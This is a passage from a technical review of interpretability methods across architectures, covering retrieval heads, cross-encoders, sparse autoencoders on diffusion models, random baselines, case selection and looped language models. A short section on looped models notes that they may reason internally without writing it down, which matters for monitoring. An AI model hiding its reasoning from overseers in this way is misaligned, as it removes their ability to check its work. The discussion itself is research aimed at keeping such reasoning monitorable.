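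Some heads also reversed their effect depending on the subject matter. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the prompt's answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so averaging over all prompts would have hidden this pattern. Sun and colleagues suggest that heads which suppress copying could explain why models lose information from the right passage. Campregher and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they come from one-sentence prompts and older models. Disabling such heads while a model answers from retrieved documents would test the explanation.

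### Retrieval heads that change during generation

In 2024 Wu and colleagues averaged over many examples to identify retrieval heads, a small set of heads in each model that copy information from long prompts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues tested whether the same heads do the copying at every token. They hid a random string in a long document and asked five models to repeat it. They counted a head as active at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model produced.

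In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, and 238 of 1,024 were active at least once. Across the five models, the active heads had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.18 to 0.46 with the fixed top 20. Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed set misses much of what happens.

These similarities are low partly because the sets differ in size. If all 13 active heads were among the fixed 20, the similarity would be 13/20, or 0.65. The measured 0.35 means that about 8 or 9 of the 13 were. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the fixed set to 100, the similarity fell to 0.124, but the highest possible value at that size is about 0.13, so nearly all the active heads were in the top 100. Lin and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the active heads don't come from a somewhat larger fixed pool, but the results fit a stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads, with different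 members active at different tokens.

Lin and colleagues also disabled the heads active at each step, which damaged retrieval far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed set. They had identified the active heads by first letting the model produce the token and seeing which heads pointed to it, so this result was likely. In a fairer comparison, a small network predicted the relevant heads from the model's internal state. The chosen heads then determined which parts of the text the model could see while answering questions that combine several facts. Predicted heads did better than fixed ones in Llama-3.1-8B (F1 of 0.559 against 0.510) but worse in Llama-3.2-3B (0.499 against 0.539), and gains were small in the other three models.

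ReDeEP's fixed selection of one to eleven heads may therefore leave out heads that are copying at a particular token. Choosing heads separately for each token might improve the context score.

### Inside the search system

The search system is often a neural network too, but its training goal differs from the language model's. A dense retriever converts the query and each document into separate vectors and compares them. A cross-encoder takes a query and a document together as input and outputs one relevance score. Its tokens attend in both directions, and it is trained to rank documents instead of continuing text.

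Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, compared a 12-layer cross-encoder with BM25, a search formula that long predates such networks. For a query $q$ and document $d$, BM25 is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}.$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. The constant $k$ makes each repetition count for less than the one before, and $b$ penalises long documents. Earlier work, such as *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022), had compared the rankings that cross-encoders and BM25 produce. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff looked for the formula's parts inside the network.

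They used path patching on pairs of documents that differ in one respect. For example, one document says that Quebec is a small city in Canada, and the other adds the word "Quebec" at the end. They traced the effect backwards from the relevance score and found these parts:

1. Heads in early layers match each query word to the same or similar words in the document. Their output also reflects repetition and document length, much as $k$ and $b$ do.
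2. Two heads in middle layers spread information about the query's rarer words to its other words.
3. Four heads in a late layer collect the results. Three of them attend more to rarer query words, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88.
4. The rarity of each word is stored mainly along one direction of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Changing that component changes how much a word counts.

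A simple linear formula built from these parts also approximated the network's scores. The evidence comes from interventions, so it is stronger than a similarity between rankings.

However, the search was designed around BM25, so it was well suited to finding BM25's parts and might have missed others. It also left out the feed-forward layers. The way the researchers chose similar words also weakens the claim that the network treats them like exact matches. For each query word, they took the candidate closest to it in the cross-encoder's own embeddings, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec", which made similar treatment more likely.

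The matching heads are the most interesting for universality because they resemble heads in language models that attend to earlier copies of the current token. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues also used activation patching to find heads that track word frequency in a dense retriever. Similar heads may therefore form under different training goals. But developers usually build these rankers from networks already trained on general text, which may have had the heads before learning to rank. Repeating the patching experiments on the network before ranking training, and on a ranker trained from scratch, would show whether learning to rank produces the heads.

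## Diffusion language models: sparse autoencoders and the controls they need

A masked diffusion language model usually has the same kinds of layers as an ordinary transformer but learns a different task. During training, a random share $t$ of the tokens in each text gives way to a special mask token, and the model predicts the missing tokens. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right],$$

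where $x_i$ is the original token and $x_t$ the partly masked text. Unlike in an ordinary language model, each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

The model starts a reply with a mask token in every position. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. It can therefore settle the end of a sentence before the beginning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that companies now use such models in production and argues that they suit interpretability, partly because the mask token is a natural baseline for measuring what a word contributes.

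In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Both have a residual stream, so SAE training was likely to run. Less predictably, they found that inserting an SAE into an early layer can improve a diffusion model's predictions.

### Choosing positions and steering at every step

In an ordinary language model, every position an SAE learns from contains a visible token. In a diffusion model, some positions are masked, and the activations there may be quite different. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on visible ones.

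The distinction between masked and visible positions means different things in the two models. LLaDA predicts a missing token from the activation at that token's own position. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dream predicts it from the activation at the previous position, as ordinary language models do. In Dream, the activation that predicts a masked token can therefore be at a visible position, and training an SAE only on masked positions would exclude that activation.

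Steering also has to change because a diffusion model reprocesses the whole text at each step. The researcher must add the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream every time, either at all positions or only at those still masked. Wang, Jiang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA, which makes the two models harder to compare.

### Dream, LLaDA and their counterparts

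The study compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and LLaDA with Llama-3-8B. As with fact recall, Dream may have inherited whatever it shares with Qwen, because Ye and colleagues started from Qwen2.5's weights. They then trained Dream on 580 billion tokens, about 3% as many as the 18 trillion Qwen2.5 was trained on.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, which makes it a better test of universality than Dream. But LLaDA differs from Llama-3-8B in training data and layer sizes as well as training task. Dream is better for finding out what diffusion training changes, since it shares a design and a starting point with Qwen. An effect that appears in both diffusion models and in neither counterpart is therefore more informative than an effect in one pair.

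Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not match features between the diffusion models and their counterparts, so their study doesn't test whether the features are universal. The baselines used to compare Pythia with Mamba would also work for such a test.

### Fidelity, labels and steering scores

For each model, Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained 36 SAEs, covering six layers and six levels of sparsity. Each had about 16,000 features and learned from 150 million tokens. They measured how well an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ matches the activation $x$ with

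$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

This version of explained variance can give higher scores than the usual one, which divides by the variation around the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0 on the usual version but would score well on this one if that average is large.

The second measure is the change in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

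$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}.$$

Reconstructions improved as more features were allowed to be active, and deeper layers needed more features to reach the same quality.

A language model then labelled features and used the labels to predict which new passages would activate them. Of the paper's four example features, one responds to mentions of the Internet of Things (93% prediction accuracy). The others respond to the letters "ht" (100%), single-letter variables in formulas (71%) and the letter "e" (29%). The examples may overrepresent spelling features by chance, but features this simple give little evidence of what a network has learned.

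The steering score is $C + 0.3P$, where $C$ is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity. The table gives scores for SAEs with 80 active features.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, SAE trained on visible positions | Dream, SAE trained on masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
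| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Wang, Jiang and colleagues say that steering scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times higher in diffusion models. The results for LLaDA at layer 26 fit this claim, with scores of 0.20 and 0.17 against 0.04 for Llama. The results for Dream at layer 23 don't, because its better SAE scored only 1.6 times as high as Qwen's. At layer 27, Qwen's score is negative, so the ratio is meaningless.

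Dream's advantage at layer 27 is still large, but it may come from repeated steering. Dream received the steering vector at all positions in each of 30 steps and could revise its remaining predictions each time. Steering Dream in only some of the steps would show how much the repeated steering contributes. The perplexity term is also ambiguous, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

In a left-to-right transformer, the activations for a token never change once the model has processed it. Another experiment found that in Dream, the deep-layer features at a position kept changing after the model had fixed the token there, as the surrounding text filled in. Some change was inevitable, but the amount depended on the order in which Dream filled in tokens. On 800 maths questions, random order gave 8% accuracy and little change in features, while two orders that started with the most confident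 predictions gave 56% and 59% accuracy and more change. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that feature changes could help in designing better orders, but the link to accuracy is a conjecture because the experiment compared only three orders, two of them very similar.

### When an SAE lowers the loss

Inserting an SAE into a language model normally raises the model's loss because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. In early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, SAEs with few active features lowered the loss. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen and Llama. In LLaDA, the reduction generally shrank as more features were allowed to be active, which suggests the benefit comes from what the SAE discards.

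Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not test why this happens. The SAE may remove noise. Every masked position starts with the same mask vector and, in early layers, contains little information from the rest of the text. If some of the variation at these positions is unhelpful, an SAE that keeps only the most common patterns could remove it.

Alternatively, the loss may fall without the model choosing the right token more often. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, is right 80% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its average loss is 0.93. If an SAE blurs the activations so that the model gives the same choices a probability of 90%, the loss drops to 0.54. Diffusion models could be more prone to this because they often predict tokens when most of the text is missing.

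The $1/t$ weighting may also contribute. It counts each masked token 20 times when 5% of the text is masked but only about once when 90% is, so a few lightly masked texts can strongly influence the average. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect, since it appeared in two models.

To separate these explanations, researchers could run the model with and without the SAE on identical masked texts, at several fixed mask rates.

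| Measurement | If the SAE removes noise | If the measure is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missing tokens predicted correctly | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Loss after adjusting the confidence of both versions on separate text | Still lower with the SAE | No longer lower |
| Unweighted loss at each mask rate | Lower at some or all rates | Lower only in the weighted average, if weighting is the cause |

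They could also test the discarded part, $e = x - \hat{x}$, directly by swapping it for the discarded part from another position. The swap should do little harm if $e$ is noise, but raise the loss if $e$ carries information about the text. They could then insert the SAE only at the positions that predict missing tokens, which in Dream are the positions just before the masks, to see whether the noise is located there.

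A third possibility is that the early layers of diffusion models are undertrained, and an SAE happens to compensate. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduced iLLaDA, which is the same size as LLaDA but was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many. If the effect is much weaker in iLLaDA, undertraining would be a plausible cause.

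This result could reveal more about diffusion models than any other in *DLM-Scope*. If the SAE removes noise, inserting it should also improve Dream's answers to maths questions, which would be easy to check.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Interpretable features may not depend on anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. One version kept the trained token embeddings, a second randomised them too, and a third used the model's weights from before training. A further control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the input carried no information about which token it was.

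A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted each label. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control with random inputs scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

There is a simple reason why a random network might give interpretable features. Suppose each input vector is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

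$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could recover structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs. They did not determine which effect explains their results.

The features themselves were not equally rich. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

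$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds only to "papers" scores 0. In trained models, the average rose with depth, as features became less tied to single tokens. In random models, it stayed low. The examples from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model respond to "trainers", "papers" and "Fest", whereas one from the trained model responds to phrases about economic development.

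Critics of the sceptical reading emphasised this difference. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores are similar because single-token features are the easiest to label. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to look much worse when inspected. The discussion also quotes a 2023 experiment at Anthropic, in which SAEs on a random one-layer model found many single-token features but few others that made sense.

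These replies are compatible with the paper. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained transformers. Their result shows that a high average label score can't establish that SAEs learn something extra.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE might also score well without learning good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests this by randomising part of the SAE while keeping the language model trained. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another does the same to the encoder's. A third lets the decoder learn, but keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

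The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
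| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels for the fully trained SAE's features were 90% accurate, compared with 88% for the SAE whose decoder stayed close to its random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so a good score on standard measures doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

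"Match" is too strong, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The fixed decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing, while the decoder near its random start did the reverse. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its SAE can still learn a good deal about where the real features lie. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature at right angles to that point. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. This supports their main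 point, though the encoder was still free to learn.

Some of the similarity may be due to noisy measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one SAE from the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. For single-feature probing, two scores from single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the fixed decoder is 0.029, below that threshold. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004. Repeating the random baselines on it would show more clearly how much training the SAE helps.

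Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *DLM-Scope* uses TopK SAEs, but this is not very reassuring, because on Gemma the random baselines stayed competitive with TopK too.

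Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, because if a random baseline scores nearly as well as a trained SAE, the test may be too easy, and the trained SAE may still have found real features.

### What interpretable features establish

When researchers train an SAE on a new architecture and find interpretable features, they show that the method transfers and that the network's activations contain sparse patterns people can relate to the input. Both findings are useful, for instance to someone who wants to search a new model for signs of a particular topic.

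The result doesn't show that the network learned those features, that it uses them, or that another architecture has them. Similar label scores would be likely even if none of these were true, so the likelihood ratio for each claim is close to 1. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish whether an SAE recovers the right features, whether people can interpret them, whether the model computes with them, and whether they are useful for a task.

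Each of the missing claims needs its own control:

- **The network learned the features.** Train an SAE on the same architecture with random weights, and compare how complex the features are as well as how easy they are to label.
- **The SAE's learned directions matter.** Compare it with SAEs whose decoder or encoder is random.
- **The model uses the features.** Change a feature and check for a specific effect on the output, compared with equally large changes in other directions.
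- **Another architecture has them too.** Match features between the models, and compare the result with a match between seed variants.

*DLM-Scope* partly covers the third control by steering, but does not compare the results with steering along other directions. It reports none of the other controls. Such gaps are common. The SAE comparison of Pythia and Mamba included random SAEs and a seed variant but no untrained networks, and *AudioSAE* did not include an untrained speech encoder.

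Diffusion models offer an unusually good version of the first control. In an ordinary untrained transformer, an SAE can find single-token features because each position starts with its own token's vector. A masked position lacks that information, so the network would have to infer the token from the surrounding text, which an untrained network can't do. Researchers could train SAEs on the masked positions of LLaDA and of an untrained copy, and record the features while the text is still masked. Features that predict the missing word in LLaDA but not in the copy would be good evidence of something LLaDA had learned.

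## What the cases have in common, and how to choose the next one

The table compares the main study in each of eight cases. The second column gives what researchers had reason to expect, whether or not they stated it as a prediction.

| Case and main study | Expectation beforehand | What the new setting removed or separated | Main controls | What researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses and steering in Mamba and RWKV (Paulo and colleagues) | The methods would work, since they need only a residual stream | Removed attention, which these methods don't use | A transformer trained on the same data, for steering and probes | The methods transfer, and steering the recurrent state also works |
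| Fact recall in Mamba (Sharma and colleagues) | The same two sites as in transformers, if that account is general | Removed attention and feed-forward layers | The same experiments on a transformer | Both sites are there, but no component plays the feed-forward role |
| Features and induction in Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Similar features and circuits, if universality holds | Removed attention | Retrained SAEs, a seed variant, random SAEs | Features match nearly as well as between seeds, and induction stores each pair one token late |
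| Retrieval in hybrids (Zeng and colleagues) | Attention retrieves, and recurrence only compresses the text | Separated attention from recurrence | Other blocks, the block's input, blocks without recurrence | Recurrent layers build the query that attention uses |
| Experts (Herbst and colleagues) | Sparser routing gives cleaner neurons, as in toy networks | Divided feed-forward layers into experts | Dense models with similar active parameter counts | One neuron in an expert often detects a concept, though selection may inflate the advantage |
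| Speech recognition (Glazer and colleagues) | The encoder represents sound and the decoder supplies context | Separated sound from text | White noise in each component, but no test on correctly transcribed words | Cross-attention sustains repetition loops, but the source of contextual bias is unsettled |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (Sun and colleagues) | Copying heads use documents, and feed-forward layers supply stored facts | Separated two sources of an answer, in the same network | Disruption of neighbouring components | A detector that works on some data, with an unconfirmed mechanism |
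| Diffusion models (Wang, Jiang and colleagues) | Inserting an SAE raises the loss | Removed left-to-right order | Comparable left-to-right models | In early layers an SAE can lower the loss, for unknown reasons |

The most informative studies used an architecture that lacked or isolated a part the existing explanation relied on. Mamba lacks both parts that the transformer account of fact recall depended on. Hybrids put attention and recurrence in separate layers, which let Zeng and colleagues show that both take part in retrieval. They note that the recurrent block that builds the query has no direct counterpart in the earlier account of gather and aggregate heads. The lenses never depended on attention, so applying them to models without it was not much of a test.

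A clear prediction wasn't enough to make a study informative. Sun et al. and Herbst et al. both made definite predictions, but detecting hallucinations and searching for the best probe tested them only weakly. Both studies needed better controls more than a better hypothesis.

As far as the papers show, nobody predicted some of the most interesting results, such as Mamba storing pairs one token late or an SAE lowering a diffusion model's loss. Researchers noticed both because they knew how a transformer behaves under the same test. The delay is well established, since three groups found it by intervening in different models, but the fall in loss is still unexplained. Even an exploratory study therefore benefits from testing a familiar model alongside the new one.

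### Expected information

Before starting a study, a researcher can estimate how much it is likely to teach. A standard measure is the expected reduction in uncertainty. If a claim $U$ has probability $p$, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the claim is certainly true or false. The expected information is the uncertainty before the study minus the average uncertainty after it, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

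The table applies this to the invented figures used earlier for a mechanism claimed to form in all language models, with a prior of 0.6.

| Step | Another transformer | A model without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Chance of success | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66 |
| Belief after success | 0.57 / 0.91 = 0.626 | 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.818 |
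| Belief after failure | 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.333 | 0.06 / 0.34 = 0.176 |
| Uncertainty after success | 0.953 | 0.684 |
| Uncertainty after failure | 0.918 | 0.672 |
| Average uncertainty after | 0.91 × 0.953 + 0.09 × 0.918 = 0.950 | 0.66 × 0.684 + 0.34 × 0.672 = 0.680 |
| Expected information | 0.02 bits | 0.29 bits |

The study of the architecture without attention offers about 14 times as much expected information, so it is the better choice unless it takes more than 14 times the resources. This assumes that the method works on the new architecture. If it works only half the time, and the researcher can't tell when, the expected information falls from 0.29 to 0.075 bits. A perfect positive control raises it to 0.145 bits, because the researcher then knows which failures to ignore.

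These differences can change the decision. For example, the transformer study might take two weeks, while the other might take ten because the researcher has to rewrite the patching code.

| Study | Weeks | Expected bits | Bits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another transformer | 2 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| No attention, method certain to work | 10 | 0.291 | 0.029 |
| No attention, method works half the time | 10 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
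| The same, with a perfect control that takes a week | 11 | 0.145 | 0.013 |

With an unreliable method, the easy study gives more information per week, and adding the control reverses the order again.

Bits per week can mislead if a researcher plans to repeat the quick study many times, because later repetitions usually add less information than the first. The measure also counts only information about $U$, so it excludes unexpected discoveries and how much anyone needs the answer.

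### Least-likely and most-likely cases

Political scientists have a similar problem, since they can study only a few countries or parties in depth. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) explain that random sampling usually isn't viable with so few cases, so researchers have to choose them for a purpose. Random sampling would be hard in interpretability too. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and research groups mostly build them for their own purposes.

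In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein recommended testing a theory on cases where it is least likely or most likely to hold. His example of a least-likely case was Robert Michels's study of oligarchy. Michels claimed that a few leaders come to control every large organisation, and tested the claim on socialist parties, whose commitment to democracy should have made them resist it. Finding oligarchy there was stronger evidence for the claim than finding it in an army would have been. A most-likely case is most informative when the theory fails, because a theory that fails where conditions favour it probably fails elsewhere too. Levy's *Case Studies* treats both as standard research designs.

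A good least-likely case is unlikely to succeed if the claim is false, and a good most-likely case is likely to succeed if the claim is true. Difficulty alone doesn't make a good least-likely case. If the method suits the architecture so poorly that the port will probably fail even if the claim is true, the port is a poor test.

Fact recall in Mamba was a least-likely case. Failures in most-likely cases are also useful. The strongest previous-token heads formed in different layers across seeds of one Pythia design, which is strong evidence against any claim that such heads have a fixed position. Tan and colleagues found that ReDeEP's link between copying and context scores was missing in Qwen3-0.6B, which is also a transformer. If their approximate measure of copying is sound, there is little reason to expect the link in more distant architectures.

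Not everyone accepts this way of choosing cases. Rohlfing, a political scientist, discusses Beach and Pedersen's argument that tracing mechanisms makes no sense with most-likely and least-likely cases. At the least, interpretability researchers can trace a mechanism only in a model that shows the behaviour. If a model can't complete a repeated phrase, its lack of an induction circuit is no evidence about how other models do it. Researchers should therefore check that a model can do the task before looking for the mechanism.

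Deciding which cases are least likely also takes judgement. Hertog, who writes on generalising from case studies, calls the older grounds for choosing cases "relatively hazy". The invented probabilities above have the same weakness. If the chance of finding the mechanism without attention when $U$ is false were 0.60 instead of 0.30, the expected information would fall from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. One remedy is to ask people who doubt the claim to estimate that chance before the study begins, since they will have to explain a success.

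### Models with a common origin

Several successes are weaker evidence than they seem if the models are related. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described this problem in a 1985 paper on comparing species. Suppose 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the groups' ancestors happened to differ in both body size and brain size, a graph of all 40 species would show a strong correlation between the traits. But nearly all of the correlation would come from that one difference between the ancestors, so the 40 points would be closer to two independent observations.

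With the figures above, ten successes on independent transformers would raise belief in $U$ from 0.6 to 0.82, as much as a single success on a model without attention. If all ten models had inherited the mechanism from one parent, belief should rise only to 0.63, as after one success. Most real collections fall somewhere in between. For estimating an average, $n$ results with a correlation of $r$ between each pair carry about as much information as

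$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent results. With $r = 0.5$, ten models count as 1.8 and a hundred as 2.0.

Shared weights are the clearest form of common origin, as with Dream and Qwen2.5. Models can also share training text, as Pythia and Mamba do, or a developer. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits for judging which number is larger in transformers from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. In studies like this, agreement between two families is better evidence of universality than agreement between two sizes of Qwen.

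However, related models are better for finding out what a design choice causes. Felsenstein's solution was to compare close relatives. The difference between two sister species arose after they separated, so each pair is an independent observation. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of steering in diffusion language models, includes such a pair, MDLM and SEDD. They have the same GPT-2 architecture and training text but different training objectives, so the objective is the obvious explanation for any difference larger than random seeds alone produce.

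Comparing unrelated models, such as Pythia and a Mamba model trained on other data, is therefore a good way to test whether a mechanism forms independently. Measuring the effect of changing one part calls for closely matched models, such as Transformer and Mamba models trained on the same data, with several seeds for each architecture.

Trott hopes that the field will eventually have a "phylogeny" of models that predicts which models share which mechanisms, and in what respects. A practical start would be to record each model's parent weights, its training data and any model it was trained to imitate, so that researchers could count independent origins instead of model names.

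### A procedure for choosing

A researcher can turn these considerations into five steps, preferably written down before the main experiment.

1. **Name the claim.** State the mechanism, the models it should apply to, and the respects in which a match is required. Trott suggests starting with mechanisms that have an obvious use in the training task and operate on the units the model processes. Induction is a good example, because copying an earlier sequence of tokens helps to predict the next one.
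2. **Find the part of the architecture that the claim depends on.** Choose a model that removes this part, isolates it or changes how it works. If the claim depends on no part of the old architecture that the new one changes, the port is mainly a check that the method runs.
3. **Write down what each rival view predicts.** The measurement should be able to give different answers under different views. If every view predicts success, a different task or a more detailed measurement may separate them.
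4. **Add a positive control.** Show that the method can find a known mechanism of about the right size in the new architecture.
5. **Measure the variation between seeds.** Use several models of each design and the same analysis for all of them. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* criticises the habit of analysing single heads without establishing that they are representative. It compares heads by the attention they give from token to token, which has the same meaning in every seed. A comparison with a recurrent model needs a measure that both designs have, such as the effect of a transplant on the answer.

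If two candidate studies pass all five steps, it can help to compare how much information each is expected to provide and the resources it would require. If neither passes all five, improving the measurement is usually better than adding more models.

### Looped language models

Looped language models are a good candidate for the next study. They run one block of layers several times for each token, which gives them more computation without more weights to store. If $F$ is the block and $h^{(r)}$ is the model's internal state after $r$ passes, the two main designs are

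$$h^{(r+1)} = F\big(h^{(r)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{(r+1)} = F\big(h^{(r)}, e\big),$$

where $e$ is a representation of the prompt. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call the first a carry loop and the second a re-read loop, because it receives the prompt again on every pass. They examine eight models from four families. Ouro and LoopUS are carry loops, and Parcae, Rec-OLMo and Huginn are re-read loops.

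Looped transformers matter for monitoring because they may do more reasoning without writing it down. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a construction in which one written token summarises many consecutive steps. It conjectures that practical looped models could move much of their written reasoning into the internal state in this way, but does not test this experimentally.

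When Kale and colleagues' twelve models had to find Alice's ball, the state first carried the key, "Alice", and a later attention layer helped produce the place. The claim to test is that some layers work out the key and others look up the place.

The claim depends on each layer running only once per token, as it does in the twelve models. A layer that works out the key at the last token can't then use that key to search the list. A looped model can, because it can reuse the same layer on the next pass, so it is a least-likely case for the claim.

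*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that the large-scale behaviour of looped models often resembles that of an ordinary model, repeated on every pass. It studied attention patterns and how useful intermediate states are for various tasks, so it leaves open whether one layer performs both steps of a two-step question. There are at least three rival predictions about this.

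| View | Where the model finds the key | Where it looks up the place | Effect of adding a third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pass performs one step | A layer in one pass | The same layer in the next pass | The answer appears one pass later |
| The passes act as one deep network | A layer in an early pass | A different layer, possibly in a later pass | The answer appears later, but not by a whole pass |
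| The first pass does most of the work | An early layer in the first pass | A later layer in the first pass | The answer still appears in the first pass, or the model fails |

A researcher could transplant the state at each layer and pass from a story with a different key, using Kale and colleagues' design to distinguish the key from the finished answer. Probes alone would be weaker evidence, because the key may remain readable long after the model has used it. The researcher should also transplant several layers at once, because one may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues found that one layer of Granite4.0-1B's Address block redirected 93% of answers, but no single layer of Qwen3.5-9B's block could redirect any.

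The simplest positive control is to replace the whole state between passes and check whether the answer changes. In a re-read loop, the researcher also has to replace $e$, because otherwise the next pass would receive the original story again and might undo the replacement. A stronger control would be a small looped model trained to produce the key after the first pass and the place after the second.

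For a seed baseline, the researcher would probably have to train small models, because released models may not come with seed variants. Training several carry loops, several re-read loops and several ordinary transformers on the same text, each from a different seed, would show whether looping changes the mechanism more than a change of seed does. The ordinary transformers should have as many layers as the looped models run in total. Untrained looped models would also help. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* uses a randomly initialised model to illustrate how states settle towards fixed points, so settling is not in itself a sign that a model has learned something.

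The large released models could then be a second test. The researcher should check their origins before counting them as separate successes. Rec-OLMo's name suggests a link to the OLMo transformers, and a model converted from a transformer could still divide functions among its components as the transformer did.

If the three views are equally likely and the experiment identifies the right one 80% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two, the expected information is 0.66 bits out of a possible 1.58. This is higher than for the study without attention, mainly because the question has three possible answers.

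### Whether methods should work on any architecture

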